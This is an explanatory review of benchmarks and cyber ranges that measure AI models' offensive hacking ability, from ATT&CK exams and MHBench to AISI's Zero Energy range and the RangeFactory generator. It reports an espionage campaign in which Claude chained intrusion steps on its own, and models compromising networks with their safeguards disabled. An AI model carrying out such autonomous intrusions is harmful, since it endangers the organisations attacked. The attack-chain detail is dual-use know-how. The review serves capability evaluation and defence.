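The simplest of the three tests is a multiple-choice exam about an unfolding intrusion. One scenario, in which the attacker tries to take control of a Windows network, covers all 14 ATT&CK tactics and 46 techniques. The exam software varies question details to make memorised answers less useful. Another test uses BloodHound, a tool that maps accounts and permissions on Windows networks. The model receives 12 questions in ordinary language and has to find the same items in the data as BloodHound's ready-made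 searches. The most realistic test uses MITRE's simulator CyberLayer, which generates networks with their own users, files and firewall rules. The model can choose from more than 60 actions based on real tools. In one small scenario, the model had to move from one machine to another, and the researchers counted the actions it needed over 15 runs.

Each exam question corresponds to a technique, so defenders can see how models perform on each technique as well as overall. In the 2024 results, models did well on questions about scheduled tasks and badly on those about brute-force password guessing. A security team could compare these results with its own defences.

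Answering questions correctly is much easier than carrying out an attack, though. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Singer and colleagues also tried a DeepSeek model, without specifying which version, on their networks of real operating systems, and found that it didn't follow instructions and couldn't execute commands correctly.

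ATT&CK can also be the basis for hands-on tests. In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), one challenge is built around a single lateral movement technique and requires the model to retrieve a flag from a remote service. This tests whether the model can use the technique, but not whether it would use it at the right point in a longer attack.

The ability to link attack steps together without human direction may matter most. Guru and colleagues examined an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers used Claude to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign used 30 techniques from 13 tactics, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk had used more techniques. The campaign stood out because Claude linked many of the steps together by itself, deciding what to investigate next and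 using stolen login details to move between systems. ATT&CK had an entry for every action Guru and colleagues recorded, but none for an AI system running a series of them on its own. A benchmark could therefore cover all of ATT&CK without testing for this ability, which was the most dangerous thing about the campaign.

### Networks modelled on public breaches

Singer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 networks on which a model has to link such steps together. Each network has 22 to 50 machines, all running real software with known flaws. The model's goal is either to copy important data or to gain full control of important machines.

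Only two of the 40 networks draw on specific breaches. The researchers designed another eight by hand, using layouts from companies' technical guides and earlier research. A program generated the remaining 30 by choosing two to four subnets, putting 7 to 15 machines in each, and placing flaws and exposed passwords at random along routes to the targets. Other ranges assemble whole networks from catalogued flaws, without basing them on any particular incident.

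One of the two breach-based networks was inspired by the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attacker has to gain access to the network's 15 devices that control physical equipment. As far as is publicly known, the real attackers reached only the company's business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Singer and colleagues also drew on other industrial attacks, which probably explains the more ambitious goal. The network doesn't reconstruct the Colonial attack, but it may be a good test of attacks on industrial equipment.

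The results depended heavily on the harness. Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only 3 of the 40 networks when it had to write its own commands. The researchers' system, Incalmo, lets a model choose broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and has conventional programs carry them out. With Incalmo, the same model succeeded on 37, and each successful attack cost at most $15 in tokens.

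Success means reaching at least one target in at least one of five attempts. Sonnet 4 with Incalmo reached every target on only 9 of the networks, even counting all five attempts together. When Singer and colleagues removed the broad tasks from Incalmo, none of ten models succeeded on any of the ten hand-designed networks. The 37 successes are therefore evidence about a model combined with a specialised attack tool, and are little evidence of what the model could do without one.

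The tool and the networks also came from the same team. Singer and colleagues argue that Incalmo can handle new network layouts if the flaws are known. But Anthropic, describing the first ten networks, acknowledged that the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and would need to add others to threaten real networks. The success rate would probably be lower on an unfamiliar company's network.

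### The Equifax breach as a network

The Equifax network is the closest of the 40 to a real event, and Singer and colleagues call it a replica. Their main source is a December 2018 report by congressional staff. The attackers exploited a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications, on two servers exposed to the internet. The flaw had been public for two months. The attackers found a file with unencrypted login details on one of the servers and used those details to reach 48 databases and copy personal data.

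| Part of the network | What the public record establishes | What the designers built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Way in | Two web servers with the same known flaw | The same |
| Login details | A readable file on one web server, with access to 48 databases | A file on one of the two servers, chosen at random, with login details for the databases and nothing else |
| Databases | 48, on a separate network | 48 machines on a second network |
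| Stolen data | Consumers' personal data | Invented email addresses, home addresses and social security numbers |
| Other machines | Little public detail | None |
| Defences | Nobody was actively monitoring the alerts for stolen data | No defenders |

The replica's 50 machines are two web servers and 48 databases. Equifax had thousands of employees, so its real network must have contained many other computers, and an intruder on the real web servers had to work out which systems were worth attention. In the replica, the only mistake of this kind an intruder can make is to break into the web server that lacks the file of login details. Sonnet 4 did this in one run with Incalmo, then tried the other server and found them.

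The contents of the file are a smaller invention, but they also affect the difficulty. Singer and colleagues note that public sources don't make clear how many other login details the file contained. They assumed there were none, so every login a model finds in it leads straight to a target. The number of databases also makes the attack look longer than it is, because copying data from each one requires the same skills.

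To study how a model finds valuable data in a large company, a designer would have to add many more machines, decide which of them the web servers could reach, and fill them with plausible files and accounts. The official report may offer some guidance, but the designer would have to guess much of this. The scenario's lack of defenders matters less than it would for most companies, because nobody at Equifax was watching the relevant alerts.

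Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete the simulation with only standard tools, without Incalmo. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model instantly recognised the flaw and wrote an exploit without looking anything up. The simulation uses the original flaw, which is famous partly because of the Equifax breach, so the model had probably read about it many times in training.

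Singer and colleagues thought the risk of memorisation was low because earlier systems failed on their networks, and they proposed keeping some future tests private. But a model can benefit from knowing one flaw in a network it has never seen. Real attackers also use what they know about old flaws, so this doesn't make the result unrealistic. However, the simulation tests whether a model can exploit a well-known weakness, and is poor evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Anthropic also reports that the model completed the simulation in only two of five attempts, and made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in that round of testing.

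### How representative past attacks are

Designers can only copy attacks that somebody noticed and described. Of the accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned, Guru and colleagues chose the 832 with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. Attackers who hid their purpose well, or whom Anthropic never caught, are missing. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, as seems likely, records like these make attackers look less skilled than they are.

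DeepMind's expert survey has a different bias, because Rodriguez and colleagues deliberately chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, including ones that could have caused catastrophic loss of life. That is reasonable for a company worried about the worst outcomes, but the costs of repeating Stuxnet are a poor guide to those of an ordinary theft of customer data. Even within the survey, costs were spread more evenly across the stages of major data breaches than across those of other kinds of attack.

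The absence of failed attempts is harder to correct. If a hundred groups try the same method and one succeeds, the incident report describes only the success, and a range based on it will contain a route that works. A model's success on that range shows that it can follow such a route when one exists, but not how often it would find one at a randomly chosen company. Irregular tries to restore some of the difficulty with obstacles and dead ends, but acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the complexity of real systems or the people who use and defend them.

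Past attacks also reflect what was worth a person's time. A human intruder might not read every file on 500 machines, while a model could do so easily. DeepMind explicitly assumes in its cost estimates that the attacker has no AI, which makes them a useful baseline but a poor prediction of what AI-assisted attackers will do. Records of AI misuse are more relevant, although the patterns of misuse are also changing. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. In the second half of the year, attackers shifted somewhat from building tools to working inside their targets' systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends for this sort of reason that companies regularly update their assumptions about attackers (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

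Evaluators often give models almost the same equipment that attackers use in AI-run attacks. In the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, the attackers ran Claude Code on a Kali Linux machine with freely available security tools. However, a human directed the campaign's final download of stolen data, whereas most evaluations leave the model to finish on its own.

Some critics think that hacking tests are too hard to be representative. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges, because criminals want money and have no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works. Flaws that are several years old still work for them. Sanabria also thinks that most compromised companies have Microsoft networks with few internal divisions.

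The consulting firm Booz Allen built a test closer to that description. The model attacks a Windows network and tries to gain control of the whole domain, the group of computers and accounts that a company manages together. Booz Allen tested 18 models in the first round, and only Claude Mythos finished, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Sanabria reports that GPT-6 Astra also finished less than a week later, and reads the charts as showing that three other models succeeded some of the time. One of the three was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

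Sanabria still doubts that such scores show a model can break into any company it targets. Booz Allen didn't publish the cost of the attacks, and Sanabria assumes that the network had no active defenders. The ranking also depended on whether a model had a harness. The model in 15th place matched the leader when Booz Allen gave it one, so a low score without a harness is weak evidence that a model is safe when someone uses it with one.

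If Sanabria is right about ordinary crime, a test that represents common attacks will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Booz Allen expects every model to pass its test within six months. Evaluators who want to keep measuring progress will have to build harder networks, which represent fewer of the attacks that companies suffer. The easy test may still matter more to a small company with an old, unpatched server, because it indicates when cheap, widely available models can carry out the attacks that the company is most likely to face.

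## The UK AI Security Institute's hand-built ranges

AISI spent much of 2026 building harder networks of this kind because models kept completing the ones it had. It has published results from three ranges, which differ in what they represent, how strong their defences are and whether the designers deliberately left a way in.

| Range | What it represents | Security | Path to the objective | First full solve reported |
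| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | A small company's network | Weak | Planted | April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Weak | Planted | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | A company doing sensitive research | Much stronger | None planted | December 2026 |

### The Last Ones

The attack on The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. It can make this estimate because the designers know every step, but an estimate is weaker evidence than timing people as they work, which AISI did for over a third of its small tasks.

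SpecterOps helped build the range, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in from outside. The range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company, so it can keep trying until something works.

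AISI's comparison of models on this range starts with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o had ten attempts of up to 10 million tokens each, while the leading models of 2026 had up to 100 million. This difference makes the improvement since 2024 look somewhat larger than it was. But AISI says the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks, so more tokens probably wouldn't have helped them much.

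Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. Anthropic then gave AISI a checkpoint saved later in the model's development, which did considerably better.

| Model | Full solves of The Last Ones | Full solves of Cooling Tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as first tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | None |
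| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the lower of the two figures for GPT-5.5, and AISI's May update gives the higher one. Ten attempts are too few for the difference to matter much, or to rank GPT-5.5 against the first version of Mythos Preview. Both models completed around 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's reading of AISI's graph. Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

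The jump in full solves between the two versions of Mythos Preview could reflect a fairly small gain in reliability at each step, because the chain is so long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and failing any one of them ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of the steps it tried would finish three times in ten, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish six times in ten.

The real steps are not equally hard. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Three of those attempts completed the attack, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway through an attack that AISI thought would take a person 20 hours.

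AISI concluded from the newer checkpoint that a model's skill can improve greatly without a new model release. A government that tests a model only once, before launch, may therefore underestimate a later version with the same name.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. An attacker must get through ordinary office systems to reach the industrial ones. The attack has only seven steps, according to the blog monkfrom.earth, but it was the harder of the two ranges for every model that AISI reported on. Even the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved it half as often as it solved The Last Ones. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty, because designers can divide an attack into as many steps as they like.

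The blog attributes GPT-5.5's failure to unfamiliar industrial protocols, which the equipment uses to communicate. That is plausible, but GPT-5.5 may instead have stalled in the office systems, as the first version of Mythos Preview did. The newer version's three solves are more informative, because finishing required some skill with both the office and the industrial systems.

Those solves are still weak evidence of what would happen at a real plant. The range has no defenders, while industrial sites usually have operators who watch the physical process for safety reasons. They might notice an intruder's effect on the equipment even if every security tool missed the intruder.

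AISI concluded from its first results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had gained access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. It also expected ranges without defences to stop showing differences between the best models, and planned ranges with hardened systems, monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

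### What a planted path settles in advance

A solve on The Last Ones is hard to apply to real companies, partly because the range has weak defences and partly because its designers planted a path through it. Stronger defences alone wouldn't fix the second problem. A designer could install every recommended security product and still leave one deliberate gap, and the model would only have to find it.

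Planting a path helps evaluators because the designers know that the objective is reachable and can list the steps, estimate how long each would take a person and give credit for partial progress. If a model fails, they usually know at which step.

Designers plan the attack path through a hand-built range in advance, using weaknesses they already understand and expect a capable attacker to be able to exploit. A model that completes the path has carried out an attack that the designers had in mind, which may be difficult and worth measuring. But its success isn't evidence that the network would have been compromised if the designers had tried to secure it, because they deliberately made it vulnerable.

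When a range has no planted attack path, a model that succeeds has found a weakness the designers left by accident, as real intruders have to do. Success is also evidence about the defences, since it shows that competent people overlooked something when they tried to secure the network. AISI's test on a copy of its own cloud platform had the same advantage, but the engineers then fixed the weaknesses the models found. AISI can leave a purpose-built range unchanged and give the next model the same test.

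Failures become harder to interpret until a model succeeds, because nobody knows before then whether any path exists. Irregular has the same difficulty with its hardest challenges on real products.

Removing the planted attack path makes a range less artificial, but the paths that remain can still be unrepresentative of those in company networks. A new range contains the oversights of a few specialists over a few months, while a company's network may contain twenty years of forgotten accounts, temporary exceptions and software that nobody dares to update. The company's network may also have had years of testing and repair.

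### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the hardest in a series of ranges that AISI built after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit an attack path in a network where nobody had intentionally planted one.

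The range was built with much more care than many real companies take over their systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that designing, building and securing it took five months. SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security architecture. The designers also used threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how, and designing against those attacks.

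Zorz describes three separate parts of the network, one for the company's general business, one for managing its systems and one for research. Each has its own Active Directory forest, a self-contained set of Windows accounts and computers, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control another. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated machine. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes tampering harder. Software on the machines looks for malicious activity and can respond automatically.

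A model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and prove it by recovering a secret belonging to the main administrator account. Internet access was off throughout.

AISI tested three OpenAI models without the cyber safeguards that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. It ran GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, using a version from shortly before the model's release.

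### Every completed run

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI excluded a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. The exclusion makes little difference, since counting the run as a failure would still give the model a 92% success rate.

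GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. News headlines used this time, although the median run took almost three times as long. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months spent building the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares making a test with passing it. A fair comparison would use the time skilled people take to break into Zero Energy.

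Both Astra models cost about $10 or $11 per hour at the median, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, where the best models of the spring still failed many of their attempts.

Twenty-three solves in 23 completed runs rule out luck as the main explanation, because some runs should have failed if the models had depended on an improbable guess. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network wasn't so badly built that any recent model could take it over, and the Astra solves show that the task Sol failed was possible. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

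Part of the very large gap between Sol and the two Astra models on this range comes from having a single objective that a model either reaches or doesn't. When a network requires several difficult discoveries in a row, a modest difference in ability around the required level can move a model from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, GPT-6 Astra roughly doubled Sol's score, a large but less extreme improvement.

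Success rates on Zero Energy already don't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but time and cost do, and they may be the more useful measures for as long as new models keep solving the range. AISI had expected the range to remain a useful test for longer, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests the first time AISI ran them. Thesis9 reports that the institute considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely how much harder. This is partly because Zero Energy has no planted path, and so no list of steps from which to estimate how long a person would take.

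The models' behaviour surprised AISI as much as their scores did. On its earlier ranges, AISI had not seen models do what it calls original and experimental security research. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired an existing one. Zorz reports that this work drew on several fields, including cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems.

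AISI's finding that the models had to devise new techniques on Zero Energy is probably more important than their success rate. A model can do well on a range full of well-known flaws by remembering how people exploited them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done on the Equifax network. Memory of published attacks must have helped on Zero Energy too, but it can't have been enough if the models needed new techniques. However, outsiders have to rely on AISI's judgment that the techniques were new, and AISI has good reasons not to publish them in detail.

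The evidence OpenAI described in September for its "Critical" rating did not include a multi-host range, and this result also fills that gap. AISI considers its Zero Energy results to support the rating for both Astra models because each carried out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

### The misconfigured router and other limits

AISI had meant the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break into an exposed machine first. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services directly from their own machine. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", a term security testers use for exercises that begin as though an intruder already has a foothold.

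The misconfigured router was at the very start of the range and let the models skip a stage that AISI wanted to test, so the results are poor evidence that the models could have broken in from the internet. One could still argue that the models found a real hole and used it, since real companies have misconfigured routers and a range with no planted path should contain accidental weaknesses.

They remain strong evidence about what happens after a break-in. The Last Ones also starts with access to the network, so the mistake made the two ranges more alike in this respect, and they can still be compared. Access to internal services was also not enough to win, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same range and never solved it.

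Some of the other limits made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's would be:

- Nobody was watching. The automated protection could act, but no security team or AI system investigated alerts and responded to them.
- AISI switched off a group of Windows protections that isolate sensitive data, including login secrets, because they didn't work well with the range's virtual machines.
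- The software had security updates only from before September 2026, so a company that updated promptly might have closed some weaknesses by November.

The lack of a responding team is probably the most serious limitation. The median GPT-6 Astra run lasted almost two days, and the models experimented as they went. A security team might have noticed a failed experiment and disconnected the machine, or might have noticed nothing. The results don't show which would have happened. They also don't show whether the models could have kept their access for long or done serious damage with it, because a run only required the model to obtain one secret.

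It is less clear whether the network's size and contents made the range easier or harder. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks. It also runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI acknowledges is unusual because most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It has no real users and no clutter from old systems, so an attacker has fewer irrelevant systems to get lost in, but also fewer careless employees and neglected servers to exploit. A model that is good at research on hardened services might find an ordinary company easier because it would need that skill less, but it might also waste a lot of time on systems that lead nowhere.

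### A floor, and two starting points

AISI says its results are "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve performance. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. On Zero Energy, a model with more skill than the range requires also can't score any higher, except by finishing sooner.

This reading is right about the models' skill, but it may not hold for their chances against a particular company. A model that solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 has at least the skill that Zero Energy requires. It could still fail against a company with working monitoring, all of its Windows protections switched on and a correctly configured router, so 100% could easily be too high an estimate of its chances there.

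The disabled safeguards also limit how far the results apply, because the public doesn't get the model in that form. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security work and reserved a more permissive version for a smaller group of approved users, whom it still monitors. AISI's results are more relevant to someone who obtains the model without its safeguards or finds a way around them.

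The NCSC treated the result as urgent despite these limits. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that progress in the most advanced models changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. That seems reasonable, since many organisations have no security team on duty, and few have had specialists spend five months securing a network as small as Zero Energy.

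AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy. It will also run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If a model succeeds only from the foothold, a company's outer defences still help stop it, and the first task is to keep intruders out. If it succeeds equally often from both, the company has to rely much more on detecting intruders already inside.

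## Networks assembled automatically from known vulnerabilities

Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI has published results from only three ranges. Public collections such as Vulhub offer hundreds of known vulnerabilities, each packaged as a container that anyone can download and attack. Software that joined such containers into networks could give evaluators hundreds of ranges for much less work. The main obstacle is that an attacker who can break into each machine separately often can't break into them one after another.

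### What has to match

Suppose a designer connects three vulnerable machines so that an attacker has to take over a web server to reach an application server, and the application server to reach a database. The designer tests each machine separately and can exploit each flaw. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the whole attack may still be impossible.

One compromise may not give the attacker what the next one requires. If the flaw in the web server only lets an attacker read files, the attacker can't run commands there to attack the application server. Jiang and colleagues call this a capability dependency.

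An exploit may also fail when it is run from a compromised server inside the network. Some exploits make the target open a connection back to the attacker, which an internal firewall may block. Others need a program that was on the attacker's own machine but is missing from the compromised server. A designer can spot some of these runtime dependencies by comparing an exploit's requirements with the firewall rules, but others appear only when somebody carries out the whole attack.

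People who build a range by hand can choose flaws that fit together and adjust the network when they don't. A program can do this only if it has a description of what each flaw requires and provides, and for a long time experts had to write those descriptions.

### Generators that rely on experts

Automatic generation began as a way to give students more variety. Costa, Russo and Armando (2020) reported in *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* that cyber ranges commonly offered only a few scenarios, sometimes just one. In their system, a designer describes the features a network should have, and software works out the details and deploys the network. This saves a lot of configuration, but the designer still has to think of the scenario.

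*Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) describes software that chooses some of an exercise's content. Someone writing an exercise can ask for a Linux server with one flaw that gives an outsider an ordinary account and another that turns the account into full control. SecGen then picks at random from the flaws that fit, so students can't copy one another's answers. It finds these flaws using labels, added by hand to each of its 24 vulnerability modules, that list the access an attacker needs and the privileges the attacker gains.

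In *CyExec∗* (Nakata and Otsuka, 2021), a scenario has fixed milestones and several interchangeable fragments that lead from one to the next. A malicious file might arrive by email in one version and from a fake website in another. Interchangeable fragments have to leave the attacker in the same position, so specialists must write them and confirm that they are equivalent. All versions of a scenario also share its overall plan.

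In *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, Skandylas and Asplund (2026) vary the plan as well. The designer describes types of subsystem and lists what each vulnerability requires and provides. A program then generates the networks by finding every arrangement that a set of logical rules allows. It closes off parts of each network with locks, such as a router that requires a login, and always places the key where the attacker can get it first. With 12 subsystems, it can produce more than 11.5 million networks.

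In a simulation, the placement of keys guarantees that an attacker can reach every objective. On virtual machines, Skandylas and Asplund note, the guarantee also depends on every vulnerability having a working exploit, and on no exploit crashing a machine or cutting a connection that the attacker needs later. The attacks vary less than the number of networks suggests, because the subsystems come in three types with six vulnerabilities each. Rearranging the same flaws may test how well a model explores, but it adds little to a test of how well the model exploits software.

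### How RangeFactory builds a range

RangeFactory, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, gets the descriptions by having AI agents attack each vulnerability and record what happens. All the agents ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Stage | Input | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack each vulnerability separately | 257 candidates | 239 components |
| Fit components together before deployment | 23,789 proposals | 1,840 candidate ranges |
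| Attack each complete network | 1,840 candidate ranges | 1,148 validated ranges |

The 257 candidates came from Vulhub and a second collection, CVE-Factory. One agent attacked each candidate using public material about the flaw, and a verifier confirmed the result against a hidden objective. A second agent then used the access the first had gained to test what else an attacker could do. RangeFactory recognises six capabilities: running commands, reading files, writing files, contacting other machines from the compromised host, finding login details, and using them to log in. It counts a capability only if a test has confirmed it, regardless of the agent's confidence.

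This worked for 239 vulnerabilities in 122 products. The other 18 failed because files were missing or the flaw didn't reproduce reliably. Each success became a component containing the vulnerable software, a list of what an attacker needs and gains, and a record of the attack that worked.

An agent turned public descriptions of company systems into five network templates. Each template has three segments, and each segment has a place for one vulnerable host, so a complete attack consists of three compromises, or hops. Each template comes in four sizes, which differ only in the background hosts around the attack path.

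RangeFactory fills the three places in order. Before adding a component, it checks that the attacker would have the necessary capabilities by that point, and that the template's firewall rules allow everything the recorded attack is known to need. If no component fits, it goes back and tries a different one in an earlier place. These checks eliminated 92% of the proposals without starting any containers. The remaining 1,840 proposals covered 460 attack paths, each at four sizes.

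In the last stage, RangeFactory deployed every candidate, and an agent attempted the whole attack using the records from the first stage. When it failed, another agent examined the evidence. If the attacker seemed to have made a mistake, it received advice and tried again. If two components were incompatible, RangeFactory rejected the range and recorded the conflict for later batches. The attacker completed the attack on 1,148 ranges.

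Deploying a candidate and attacking it for the first time took 16.2 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for each range that RangeFactory kept. These figures leave out the separate attacks on the 257 vulnerabilities, which only have to happen once, and the human work of choosing sources and writing reusable checks, which Jiang and colleagues didn't record. Even if the omitted work took several months, the work per range would still be tiny compared with building one by hand.

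The 1,148 ranges contain 287 attack paths, each at all four sizes, so no path passed at some sizes and failed at others. This uniformity is surprising because an agent's results usually vary a lot between attempts. The four results for each path were probably not independent, so 287 is the better measure of RangeFactory's output.

### Networks that start but can't be attacked

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the matching helps by comparing four ways of combining components, with 200 proposals for each.

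| How the components were chosen | Network started correctly | Agent completed the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By published descriptions of the flaws and services | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By tested capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| By tested capabilities and known runtime needs | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Of the 200 random networks, 177 started correctly, but only 8 had an attack path that the agent could complete. Using published descriptions of the vulnerabilities to assemble networks made such paths slightly more common, while using capabilities confirmed by attacking each vulnerability first made them much more common. This is good evidence that the testing was worth the effort.

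Checking that the machines are running reveals very little about whether an attack can be completed. The share of networks that start correctly barely changes, while the share with a completed attack rises fifteenfold. Even with all the matching, 190 of the 200 networks passed the deployment checks but only 120 had a completed attack. An evaluator who relied on those checks would have accepted the other 70 and blamed the models for failing on them.

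The diagnoses in the last stage also helped the agent complete 31 attacks that it had first failed, compared with 14 when it was just given 100 more turns. Remembering conflicts reduced the number that recurred in the next batch from 21 of 24 to 8.

*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, November 2026) lets a language model propose a network from a plain-language request, but accepts only parts that it can match to a catalogue of installable software. All 226 scenarios in the dataset passed every check, though by a less demanding standard. The software confirmed that services were running, files were in place and firewalls blocked what they should. But 457 of the 867 steps depend on exploiting a vulnerability, and ScenarioForge leaves those exploits to the participants or to separate attack software. The checks therefore show that the exercises are ready to start, but not that they can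 be completed.

This may be good enough for a class with an instructor who can step in when something doesn't work, but it is riskier for evaluating a model.

Acosta and colleagues' other experiment shows how much a catalogue helps at the design stage. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote network files directly, with detailed guidance on the format, 41 of 50 produced a network that could be built. When the same model used ScenarioForge, all 50 networks could be built, but only 47 passed the checks run after the machines were switched on at the first attempt.

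A range can also work perfectly but be unrealistic. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses ARCeR, another system that builds ranges from plain-language descriptions, and calls it an open problem to tell whether generated ranges reflect current threats or are merely well-formed. Completing an attack shows that a path exists, but not that a real company's network would have a similar one.

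An independent audit of 150 RangeFactory ranges found that in 146 of them, the vulnerability still had its original effect on security after assembly. In 142, the recorded requirements and gains matched what happened during the attack. If the sample is typical, only about 30 of the 1,148 ranges contain a flaw that no longer has its original effect, even though an agent completed the attack.

### Results on RangeBench

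Jiang and colleagues use the 1,148 ranges as a benchmark called RangeBench. They tested four models, none of which received the attack records. Each model had one attempt per range in each setting, limited to 300 turns and one hour. The results below are for the easiest setting, in which the model receives a network map, the name of the flaw on each target and any login details it needs.

| Model | Took the first host | Took all three | Finished after taking the first |
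| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

RangeBench also gives partial credit. In each run, a model scores one third for each host it takes in order, and its progress score is the average over all its runs. Kimi-K3 took the first host in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%, so its progress score is the average of these rates, 64.6%.

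Between a quarter and almost half of the runs that took the first host failed to finish, but all four models did better per host after the first one. Kimi-K3 took the first host 74% of the time and, once it had taken a host, took the next one about 87% of the time at both later stages. If its rate had stayed at 74%, it would have finished 40% of its runs instead of 55.7%. Jiang and colleagues call the failure to finish a "sustained-compromise gap", but the rates don't show that models are worse at continuing an attack than at starting one.

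The later hosts were not necessarily easier. Runs in which a model refused the task or struggled with its tools probably tended to fail at the first host, so the runs that got further were already more likely to succeed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the difficulty of later exploits from that of keeping a long attack going would require runs that all start from the same foothold. The gap may exist only because a model has to succeed three times instead of once.

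Detailed information about a range helped models much more than a map alone. With only an entry address and an objective, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges. Adding a map raised this to 20.1%, and adding the flaws, services and login details raised it to 55.7%. Weaker models gained fewer percentage points from the same information, but their success rates rose more in proportion, with GPT-5.6-Luna's increasing fivefold. The flaws, services and login details were added together, so the results can't show whether the login details or the names of the flaws helped more.

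Jiang and colleagues recorded further runs of Kimi-K3 as possible training data. With only the address, the model took control of at least one host in 46% of runs and finished in about a third of those. With all the information, it took control of at least one host in 74% of runs and finished in about three quarters of those. The extra information made it easier to get in, but it helped more afterwards, when a model without it has to work out what else is on the network and which of it is vulnerable.

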